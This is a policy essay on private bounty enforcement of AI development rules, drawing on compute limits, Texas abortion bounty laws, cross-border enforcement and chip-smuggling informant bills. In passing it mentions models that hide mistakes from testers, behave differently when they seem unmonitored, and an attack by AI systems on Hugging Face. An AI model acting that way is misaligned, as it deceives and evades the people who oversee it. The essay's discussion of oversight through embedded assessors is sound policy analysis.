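Suppose the law forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a company approves a run of 8 × 10^25. A contractor who manages the company's chips increases the number of training steps by half, which will bring the run to 1.2 × 10^26. The contractor waits until the run crosses the limit, copies the records and reports the company. The fine and the bounty are again $20.1 billion and $100 million. The contractor spent almost nothing to stage the violation, because the company paid for the chips and the electricity.

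A rule like the SEC's would deny the contractor the bounty if investigators learned the truth. It would also have to cover reports by the contractor's friends. But if a manager had quietly told the contractor to enlarge the run, the contractor would be the government's best witness. In both cases, the log would show the contractor's account making the change, and the company would say that it knew nothing.

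No AI bounty scheme exists, so what follows is inference about the records that investigators would need to tell these cases apart.

| Record | What it could show | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approval for each run, with a maximum size | Whether managers agreed to exceed the limit | Managers can sign for a small run and ask for a larger one in person |
| Log of who started the run and changed its settings | Whose account made the run illegal | The person may have followed orders, or someone else may have used the account |
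| Running total of computing used, with automatic warnings | When the company could have stopped the run | Staff may not have read the warnings |
| Messages about the run | Who suggested enlarging it and who objected | The important conversation may have taken place over lunch |
| Log of who opened these records | Roughly when the enforcer found out | A colleague may have told them earlier |

If an AI agent had changed the settings, investigators would also need the instructions it had received and the name of whoever wrote them.

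The company would normally keep all these records, and the contractor might be able to alter them. Each would have a reason to alter the records, since $20.1 billion or $100 million could depend on a single log entry. An outside body would therefore need to receive a copy during the run, in a form that neither side could edit later.

An even safer approach would be to stop a run automatically at its approved size unless two employees agreed to extend it. A lone contractor could not then stage a violation, and a company that had ordered a violation would find it harder to blame it on one. The law could encourage such controls by setting a penalty much lower than $20.1 billion for a company that has them if an outsider defeats them. Otherwise, anyone able to change a setting on the company's chips could threaten it with ruin.

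## Unclear rules, hidden evidence and over-deterrence in AI work

An enforcer earns a bounty only if a court finds that the target broke a rule. In the example of the staged training run, this was easy to prove because the rule set a numerical limit and the log showed that the run had exceeded it. Suppose an engineer instead discovers that a new model hides its mistakes from the people who test it. This may be more dangerous than a run slightly over the limit, but the engineer can't earn a bounty unless a law forbids it in terms that a court can apply to a particular model.

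Legislators could limit the computing power that developers use in training, limit what their models can do, or require developers to take reasonable care.

### Limits on computing power

Several laws already set thresholds based on the number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26. Exceeding a threshold brings extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but none of these laws bans larger models.

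A rough formula for training a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth more than a 10^26 limit would allow. An engineer who knew both figures could work this out on the back of an envelope, and records of chip use could confirm it.

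The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. By the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched it on many tests with a model that took about 3 × 10^24. A 10^25 limit would have stopped the first and allowed the second. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, then after t years a limit of L allows models as capable as those that once needed

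L × a^t

Past estimates suggest that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given capability by a factor of around three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would within two years allow models that would originally have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Progress may now be faster still. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that AI caused most of the speedup. A compute limit would therefore not measure this speedup.

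Companies could also stay under a limit by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by running an existing model longer on each problem. The same limit might apply to an enormous weather model that endangers nobody.

### Limits on what a model can do

A capability limit would follow the danger more closely, but it is very hard to measure. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026, the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report called it plausible that the true factor was above 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe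 was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

In November, Anthropic published a document saying that its newest model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

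Suppose that crossing this threshold had carried a $20.1 billion fine. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the acceleration at about 1.9, but other assumptions that fitted the data about equally well gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An insider who reported Anthropic in August might have been right, and each side could have hired honest experts to support its position. A capability limit also rewards a company for skipping tests, since that is the easiest way to avoid proof that a model is too capable.

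### A duty to take care

California's legislature tried the third approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it.

A duty of care doesn't go out of date, because courts can ask what a careful developer would have done at the time. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In a version adapted to AI, a developer is careless if it skips a precaution for which

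c < d × h

where c is the cost of the precaution, d is how much it reduces the chance of a disaster, and h is the harm a disaster would do. Suppose $100 million of testing would halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. If the risk is 0.1%, the testing prevents $5 billion of expected harm, and skipping it is grossly careless. If the risk is one in a million, the testing prevents only $5 million of expected harm, and skipping it is reasonable. Respectable experts disagree by at least that much.

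| Rule | What a court must decide | How a company might get round it | Who might be punished unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | How many operations the training took | Use more efficient methods, or copy a larger model's answers | The maker of a large but harmless model |
| Capability limit | What the model can do | Avoid the tests that would show it | A company whose model turned out better than it expected |
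| Duty of care | What a careful developer would have done | Produce paperwork that looks careful | A company whose experts sincerely disagreed with the court's |

The compute limit is the worst of these at tracking danger. But it suits a bounty scheme best, because it is the only one an engineer could check alone before risking their career on a report.

### Leaving the definition "a little fuzzy"

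Extinction Bounties says the details of what counts as a violation "can, and probably should, be left a little fuzzy", and offers examples instead of a definition. Existing models and products built on them would be allowed, even products that combine several AI agents. Training a more powerful underlying model would probably deserve a fine.

There is a sensible case for leaving the rule vague. If a company knows that the limit is 10^26, it will plan a run of 9.9 × 10^25. If it doesn't know where the limit is, it has to stay well below it. A vague rule can also cover training methods that nobody had thought of when the law was passed. Tax authorities use broad anti-avoidance rules for much the same reasons.

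The case gets much weaker when the fines are enormous. A company that goes by average gains and losses will abandon a perfectly lawful project if

r × F > g

where r is the chance that a court will punish the project anyway, F is the fine and g is what the project is worth to the company. With a $20.1 billion fine and a company rich enough to pay it, a project worth $50 million isn't worth doing if r is above 0.25%. Few lawyers could promise a client less risk than that under a deliberately fuzzy rule.

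Companies would probably drop safety research first, because it earns them little even though it can be worth a great deal to the public. A company would have to stop a safety project worth $2 million to it if the risk of being fined were just 0.01%, but would go ahead with a frontier model worth $30 billion even if the fine were certain. Safety research can also look like a violation. For example, a team testing whether training can remove deception from a model may first have to train a deceptive one.

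Extinction Bounties calls this chilling of useful work perhaps the biggest concern about its scheme. It attributes the problem to the combination of massive fines and poorly defined violations, but its own proposal has both. American courts might not enforce such a vague law anyway, since they can strike down a penal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

### What happened in Texas

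Texas used a similar scheme to enforce an abortion ban. SB 8, which took effect in September 2021, banned abortion once a doctor could detect cardiac activity in the embryo, usually at about six weeks. State officials could not enforce the ban, but any private person could sue anyone who performed a forbidden abortion or "aided or abetted" one, and collect at least $10,000 plus legal fees.

A doctor could do a scan to tell whether an abortion broke the rule, but nobody could know how much they might owe, or for what. The law did not fully define aiding and abetting, and enforcers had four years to sue. Defendants could not even rely on a court ruling that was in force when they acted, if a later court overturned it.

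Clinics in Texas performed almost 2,200 abortions in the law's first month, about half as many as a year earlier, according to Guttmacher Institute's *New Evidence*. *Association of Texas' 2021 Ban on Abortion in Early Pregnancy* also counted Texans who went to clinics in surrounding states. TxPEP, the University of Texas research project behind the study, reports that the combined number of abortions fell by 33%. More than 1,000 Texans a month travelled for an abortion, too few to offset the fall in Texas. The Guttmacher Institute found Texan patients in at least 12 states that don't border Texas.

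Others turned to abortion pills. Requests from Texas to Aid Access, which mails them from abroad, jumped from about 11 a day to almost 140 in the law's first week, then settled at around 30. Not everyone who requested pills will have used them, so nobody knows exactly how many abortions were hidden this way.

Hardly anyone sued under the law. Alan Braid, a doctor in San Antonio, announced in a newspaper that he had performed an illegal abortion, because he wanted a court to test the law. At least three people then sued him, including one who also opposed the law. In December 2022, a Texas judge dismissed that plaintiff's case because the abortion had not harmed him.

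Most of the abortions that continued after the 50% fall were early ones that SB 8 allowed. Clinics therefore seem to have obeyed almost completely for fear of being sued, though hardly anyone brought a suit. (Abortions in Texas later fell to fewer than 10 a month, The Texas Tribune (2022) reported, but by then the state had banned early ones too.) The clinics' response to SB 8 is the best real-world evidence that the mere prospect of enforcers can stop an activity.

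The deterrent effect on clinics may not carry over to AI companies. Clinics are easy to find, they make little money from each patient, and a few dozen suits could ruin one. No clinic stood to make $30 billion by taking the risk. Patients did have strong reasons to continue, and they often found another way to get care.

The law also seems to have discouraged things it did not forbid. Whitney Arey and colleagues interviewed Texas clinicians for a 2022 article, and some were unsure whether they could even tell patients about clinics in other states. Under a similar law for AI, an outside expert might refuse to advise a company on safety, in case a court later decided that the advice had helped the company train a forbidden model.

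### How companies might hide the evidence

A company that expected its staff to report evidence for bounties could limit how much they see, for example by dividing them into small teams that don't know one another's work. This would also make accidents more likely. Suppose one team notices that a model behaves oddly when its inputs suggest it isn't being monitored, and another has just changed the training data. Neither fact is alarming by itself, and the two teams may never discuss whether they are connected.

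The company could also write less down, as Google did when it feared antitrust cases. For years, Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and it encouraged staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. In 2024, the federal judge Amit Mehta criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Cyber insurers have similarly been reluctant to collect details of attacks. An AI company's safety findings are more valuable than those messages or attack details, because the next team needs them to avoid repeating a mistake.

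Some of this information now comes out voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If a vague rule carried a $100 million bounty, any report in that system might win the bounty for the first person to copy it, so the company's lawyers would probably want to close the system.

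Rewards could also lead insiders to bypass their managers, even when a warning might fix the problem within a week. Suppose an engineer has an 80% chance of winning the $100 million bounty by going straight to the government. If warning a manager first creates a 30% chance that a colleague will report sooner or that the company will confess, the warning costs the engineer $24 million on average.

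The evidence from existing programmes is fairly reassuring. In the SEC programme's first decade, about four in five employees who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed relators in drug fraud cases for a 2010 article and found that 18 of the 22 insiders among them had first tried to fix the problem internally. These figures don't prove that rewards have no effect, because they leave out people whose companies dealt with the problem, and nobody knows what the same people would have done without a reward. The rewards were also far smaller than $100 million.

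The SEC's rules protect internal reporting. If someone tells their company first and the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats them as having reported on the earlier date, and using the internal system can increase their award. An AI bounty law could copy this, though 120 days is much too long if a dangerous model is already running. It would also need to protect people from retaliation from the moment they speak to a manager. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people from retaliation only if they have already reported to the SEC.

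### Inspectors inside the companies

Governments could instead learn what happens inside AI companies by having outsiders work there. Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow this in the autumn of 2026, though no law required it. One advantage is that outsiders could spot problems while a model is still being developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

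METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an outsider can learn. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company gave METR internal data and let it interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR, which took no payment, found that the private version of Anthropic's August report was less confident than the public one. An enforcer would have had no reason to look for this difference, because no law set the threshold and so no penalty could follow.

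Anthropic kept control of the evidence. It could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a fair worry in a field where many people want everyone to slow down. But readers can't check METR's conclusions against the removed details, so they have to trust METR.

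Anthropic widened METR's access in October, during the study. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

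| Assessor | Access | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November report) | About 11 weeks of internal data, with staff interviews | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, though not merely because it is unfavourable; and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
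| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The assessors can at least tell the public when these limits affect their conclusions. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no public official is listed as a recipient.

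The rule about talking to staff matters most for enforcement. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer therefore could not report a problem quietly through the assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

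Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because its staff have close social ties to the industry and Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. The second reason is stronger, because an AI company can decline to renew a pilot with an assessor who finds too many problems, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

Insiders can notice violations without anyone's permission, but they may misunderstand what they see. Assessors can put the evidence in context but see only what the company agrees to show them. A law could combine these strengths by giving assessors a right of access, letting any employee talk to them in confidence, and requiring that a regulator receive their unredacted findings. The regulator could then ask assessors to check insiders' tips. Assessors should not be eligible for bounties, because no company would willingly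 open its records to someone who could earn $100 million by reporting what they contain.

### Clear limits, advance rulings and safe harbours

The simplest way to avoid over-deterrence is to reserve the largest fines for violations that anyone can check, such as training above a published compute limit or failing to file a required test result. A regulator could enforce the vaguer duty of care with smaller fines and no bounty. The largest fines would then miss dangerous models trained with little computing power, so the regulator would need to revise the limit often. Each new limit should apply only to training runs that start after its publication. Otherwise, a lawful project could become a $20.1 billion violation halfway through.

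A company that was still unsure could ask for a ruling before it started. In a bounty scheme, this would work only if the ruling bound private enforcers as well as the government. A letter from SEC staff saying that they would not recommend action against a plan does not stop a private investor from suing over it. Rulings would also have to be quick, and cheap enough for a university laboratory to afford. The regulator would need to withdraw a ruling's protection from anyone who had described their project misleadingly.

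Safe harbours protect a whole class of activity, so people don't have to ask each time. American pilots have had one since the 1970s. They can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days. An AI law could similarly protect a company that promptly reported an accidental breach and stopped the run. This would give the company a reason to keep good records and encourage its staff to speak up.

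Safety researchers may create a dangerous-looking model on purpose, so they need a different kind of protection: an exemption in the bounty statute itself. A promise by prosecutors would not be enough. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that law also allows private lawsuits, which the policy doesn't cover.

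A company could abuse an exemption for safety research by calling its next product a safety experiment. To prevent this, a legislature could limit the exemption to projects that researchers register in advance, run in a secure environment and keep below, say, 10^25 operations. Many academic experiments would qualify, but a study of deception that required a frontier-sized model would not. A team planning such a study could apply for an advance ruling and accept an embedded assessor who would check that the model never left the laboratory.

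## Enforcement across borders

Advance rulings and embedded assessors help only where a government has authority over the developer. Suppose a country bans training runs above 10^26 operations and sets a $20.1 billion fine and a $100 million bounty. If an enforcer learns that a developer abroad has exceeded the limit, the enforcer needs a law that covers work done abroad, a court with power over the developer, and evidence the court can use. Someone must then collect the fine, perhaps by asking a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment.

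A failure at any of these points ends the case. If the chances of success are 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, the overall chance is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4%

These figures are only illustrative, but the chance of punishment was 33% in the earlier example of a developer at home. A larger fine may not make up for the lower chance of punishment abroad. The fine would have to be about $700 billion for the developer to expect to lose $10 billion, and a foreign judge would be even less likely to enforce a fine that large.

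### Whether the law covers work done abroad

American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued over misleading figures from the bank's Florida mortgage company. The Supreme Court rejected their claim, even though some of the alleged deception took place in Florida, because the law covered only shares bought in the United States or on an American exchange.

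Congress responded within a month by letting the government pursue some securities frauds abroad, but it did not do the same for private lawsuits. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court held that parts of the federal racketeering law covered crimes abroad, but that private people could sue only over injuries they had suffered in the United States. An AI bounty law meant to reach development abroad would therefore have to extend both its ban and the enforcer's right to sue beyond the United States.

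Careful drafting could extend a bounty law to AI development abroad, but other governments might not accept the result. Countries commonly regulate their own citizens abroad, and some also regulate foreign conduct that has serious effects at home. A disaster that could kill anyone would have such effects in every country. If the risk of one were enough to justify jurisdiction, every country could fine every AI developer in the world, even for research that the developer's own government had approved.

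### Reaching the developer and its records

A court also needs power over the developer itself, and selling a product in a country doesn't always give that country's courts this power. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina, although its American subsidiary sold many cars in California. A developer that sold its chatbot to Americans could similarly argue that an illegal training run abroad had nothing to do with those sales. The argument would be weaker if that run had produced the model behind the chatbot.

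Congress may have more room than the states to subject foreign developers to lawsuits in American courts. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that treated certain activities by Palestinian organisations as consent to face terrorism suits in those courts. Congress might try to make foreign developers accept lawsuits over their training runs as a condition of selling AI services in the United States.

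A developer with no business in the country where it is sued can ignore the case. The court may then rule for the enforcer by default, but the enforcer still has to collect the money.

Evidence is harder to get from abroad, especially for a private person. Prosecutors can ask foreign governments for help under treaties that private enforcers generally cannot use. A separate international convention covers evidence for civil and commercial cases, but countries could disagree about whether a suit for a $20.1 billion penalty is civil. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. American courts can order a company to hand over records despite such a foreign law, but the order works only if the company has something to lose in the United States.

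### Whether other countries would treat a bounty as a punishment

Courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' punishments. In the leading case, *Huntington v. Attrill*, Huntington had lent money to a New York company. Attrill, a director, had falsely certified that shareholders had paid in all the company's capital, and New York law made directors who did this personally liable for the company's debts. Huntington won a judgment for about $100,000 against him in New York and tried to collect it in Maryland and Canada.

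The US Supreme Court ruled for Huntington in 1892. It asked whether the New York law was meant to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to someone the offence had injured. Huntington had lost money, so the judgment was not penal and other states had to honour it.

A year later, the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Canada, reached the same result. It said that the penalties a foreign court should not enforce include those recovered by "a member of the public in the character of a common informer", because such a person acts for the whole community. An enforcer who sues for a bounty closely fits this description. A legislature therefore can't turn a punishment into an ordinary debt just by letting a private person collect it.

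| Judgment | Who gets the money | Would a foreign court treat it as penal? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for an AI accident | The people harmed | Probably not |
| False Claims Act damages | The government and the relator | Perhaps in part, because the damages are tripled |
| Fixed award to a stranger | The enforcer | Probably |
| Fine under Hanson's scheme | The state, which pays the enforcer separately | Almost certainly |

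A government can sometimes improve its chances of enforcing its law abroad by seeking compensation for victims. In *SEC v. Manterfield* (2009), an English appeals court helped the SEC freeze a man's assets because the SEC meant to return the money to defrauded investors. An AI regulator could likewise seek compensation after an accident with identifiable victims, but not after a dangerous training run that had hurt nobody.

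Some countries go beyond refusing to enforce foreign judgments. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 stops British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages, and it also lets some British defendants sue to recover the part of their payment that exceeded compensation. A country that wanted to protect its AI industry could pass a similar law against bounties, and an enforcer with property there might then have to return the $100 million.

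### Texas and the states that protect abortion providers

American states are already fighting over a law of this kind. Texas's HB 7, which took effect in December 2025, extends the approach of the state's earlier abortion law, SB 8, to people who mail abortion pills into Texas. Private people can sue those who make, prescribe or send the pills for at least $100,000 per violation, but they cannot sue the woman who takes them. A close relative of the fetus can keep the whole award, while a stranger keeps a tenth and the rest goes to charity.

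New York, California and several other states have passed shield laws to protect doctors who send abortion pills to patients in other states. These laws typically stop state officials from helping with out-of-state investigations and lawsuits, and some let the doctor sue the person who sued them. The US Constitution normally requires states to honour each other's court judgments, but the Supreme Court has long made an exception for penal judgments.

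The first major test came before HB 7 took effect. Texas's attorney general sued Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, for sending abortion pills to a Texan. She did not respond, and in February 2025 a Texas judge ordered her to pay more than $100,000. A county clerk in New York refused to file the judgment, citing the state's shield law. Texas took the clerk to court in New York, where a judge later dismissed the case. Texas was in a weak position under *Huntington* because it was a state suing for a civil penalty.

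A private suit could be harder for the shield states to resist. In July 2025, a Texas man sued a California doctor in federal court for allegedly supplying pills that his girlfriend took, and he added a claim under HB 7 once it was in force. He claims a loss of his own, so his case looks more like Huntington's. A stranger who sued under HB 7 would look much more like a common informer, especially since nine-tenths of the award would go to charity.

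If an AI bounty law copied HB 7, most of its enforcers would be in the stranger's position. They would also lack the constitutional argument, because countries have no general duty to honour each other's judgments. But a shield law protects a doctor only in states that have one. Louisiana has charged Carpenter with a crime, so she has good reason to stay out of that state even though New York's governor refused to extradite her.

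### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

The first American AI bounty to cross borders may be in export control. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have tried to evade the rules. In one case, they allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. At least eight Chinese networks have reportedly made deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds.

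The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that the government collects. Informants would not have to be American, which is sensible because the person who unpacks a smuggled server probably works in Asia. The bill excludes anyone on certain sanctions and export blacklists, but an ordinary employee of a blacklisted company could still qualify. Informants could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to be paid, and they would be paid only if they submitted the information under penalty of perjury.

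The maximum civil fine for an export violation is usually twice the value of the transaction. A network that smuggled $100 million of chips could owe $200 million, and the informant could receive $20 million to $60 million if the government collected the full fine. The government may collect very little if the smugglers used shell companies abroad. Under the bill, the Commerce Department "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC must pay informants who qualify.

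Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It could ban people who sent several reports that were not credible. These are useful protections against unread tips and prolific complainers, but the bill requires only that investigations finish within a "reasonable" time.

Some of the bill's wording fits financial fraud better than smuggling. Compliance staff generally could not claim an award for what they learned in their jobs unless reporting was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm", and chips that reach a foreign army might do serious harm that isn't financial. The bill also denies awards for information obtained by breaking American criminal law, but it has no separate rule for people who took part in the smuggling, so a warehouse worker who had knowingly packed illegal shipments might be unsure of qualifying and might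 well stay quiet.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026. It was pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The Office of Representative Kean describes a House companion bill with the same range of awards.

### What the Nvidia affair shows about detection

In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, then returned to his job later that month. The scandal drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tatlow (2026) notes in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

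The government was suspicious of Megaspeed before the scandal. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) dates the first inquiry to 2024, so a tip in 2025 that merely named the company would have added nothing. The Justice Department later took over with a criminal investigation, and prosecutors had announced no charges by the start of December 2026.

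Proof was harder to get. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025 and questioned the executive, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, pointed out that the chips had never entered the country and said, "We do not enforce America's export controls". Singapore was, however, investigating possible false declarations under its own law. It complains that it asked American authorities for help and received little.

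A bounty might have helped here by prompting someone at the data centre where the chips ended up to photograph their serial numbers, which would have been far stronger evidence than another suspicion. Nobody knows whether anyone there was able to do this or would have come forward.

More evidence would not have helped if officials couldn't pursue it. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says Commerce Department staff faced limits on investigating Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer called a senior official. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

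Sellers may also be poor at detecting violations by their own customers. A New York Times investigation found that Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs that its chips were reaching China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). A company has a reason not to ask questions that would lose it a sale, while an informant who earns a share of the fine has a reason to look for violations.

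Technology could do some of this work without informants. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced chips are, such as signals that reveal their location. Nvidia's trade association called such requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman saying that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. The act is one of several export measures that lawmakers have tried to attach to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes this move as an escalation of the rivalry with China.

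Tracking would show where a chip was but not who was using it. According to *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (Ripon Advance, 2026), export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them through the cloud. Such rentals were legal in June 2026, when lawmakers proposed making cloud companies check their customers' identities, so an informant who reported one then would not have exposed a violation. In November, the Commerce Department issued a new chip rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal.

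### Foreign tips, local assets and travel

It is easier to get information from abroad than to enforce a court judgment there. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC received the most foreign tips from Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. China's place on this list suggests that Chinese AI engineers might report too, but the list doesn't show how good the tips were or how many came from each country, and one person who sent many tips could have put a country on it.

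The SEC can raise an award when part of a violation happened abroad, because its staff would have had more trouble finding the evidence themselves. In 2014, it awarded more than $30 million to an informant living abroad. The informant's location did not matter because the SEC had brought the case in the United States against a target it could reach.

Protection from retaliation does not extend across borders as readily. In the same year, a federal appeals court held that the SEC programme's protections did not cover a compliance officer for Siemens in China. The chip bill could have the same gap. It lets foreigners earn awards but does not clearly prohibit an employer in Malaysia, for example, from firing a worker for reporting.

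A fine works best against a foreign company that has property in the country imposing the fine. A developer with $100 billion at home but only $4 billion in the enforcing country is in much the same position as one that can't pay. The risk of losing $4 billion won't stop a project worth $30 billion, and the developer could move the money before a court froze it.

Hanson's compulsory insurance could help if the government required foreign developers to buy cover from a local insurer before selling in the country. The insurer would then owe the fine, so nobody would need a foreign court to collect it. This would not reach developers that don't want to sell in the country, because they would have no reason to buy the policy.

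The threat of losing suppliers can deter a company more than a fine. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed in 2017 to pay about $1.2 billion for breaking American export and sanctions laws. In 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had misled it and banned American companies from supplying ZTE. ZTE soon stopped most of its operations, and it paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow to have the ban lifted. Foreign AI developers that rely on American chips would be similarly vulnerable. But only a government can impose such a ban, so private enforcers would again contribute only information.

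A country could also arrest foreign AI executives and researchers when they travel, but it could expect its own citizens to be detained in return. In 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport because American prosecutors had accused her of deceiving a bank about business in Iran. Within days, China detained two Canadians, and it released them almost three years later, just after she was allowed to go home. Extradition also normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so it would not help against a developer whose own government had approved its work.

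### Luring and abducting targets

The 2022 essay that imagined an Arkansas bounty law predicted that high bounties would lead people to bring outsiders into the state and collect bounties on them. It warned that someone from Massachusetts might not be safe on a winter holiday.

American courts can often hear a civil case against a person who received the legal papers while briefly in the state. In *Grace v. MacArthur* (1959), a court in Arkansas accepted this even for a man who received them on an aeroplane flying over the state. But an Arkansas court could hold a visitor liable for earlier research in Massachusetts only if Arkansas law could validly cover that research.

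Enforcers who wanted the $100 million would have a reason to lure targets into their own jurisdiction. A fake conference invitation would be the cheapest way. Courts discourage this kind of deception in civil cases. In *Wyman v. Newhouse* (1937), a woman persuaded a former lover to visit her in Florida by pretending she was about to leave the country for good, and a deputy sheriff served him with legal papers at the airport. She won a $500,000 default judgment, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce it because she had obtained it by fraud.

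Criminal courts have been more tolerant, even when force was used. In 1990, the US Drug Enforcement Administration offered $50,000 plus expenses for the delivery of Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor accused of helping to torture one of its agents. A group of Mexicans abducted him and flew him to Texas. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the abduction did not prevent a trial, and the trial judge then acquitted him for lack of evidence. An AI bounty of $100 million would be 2,000 times as large as the agency's offer.

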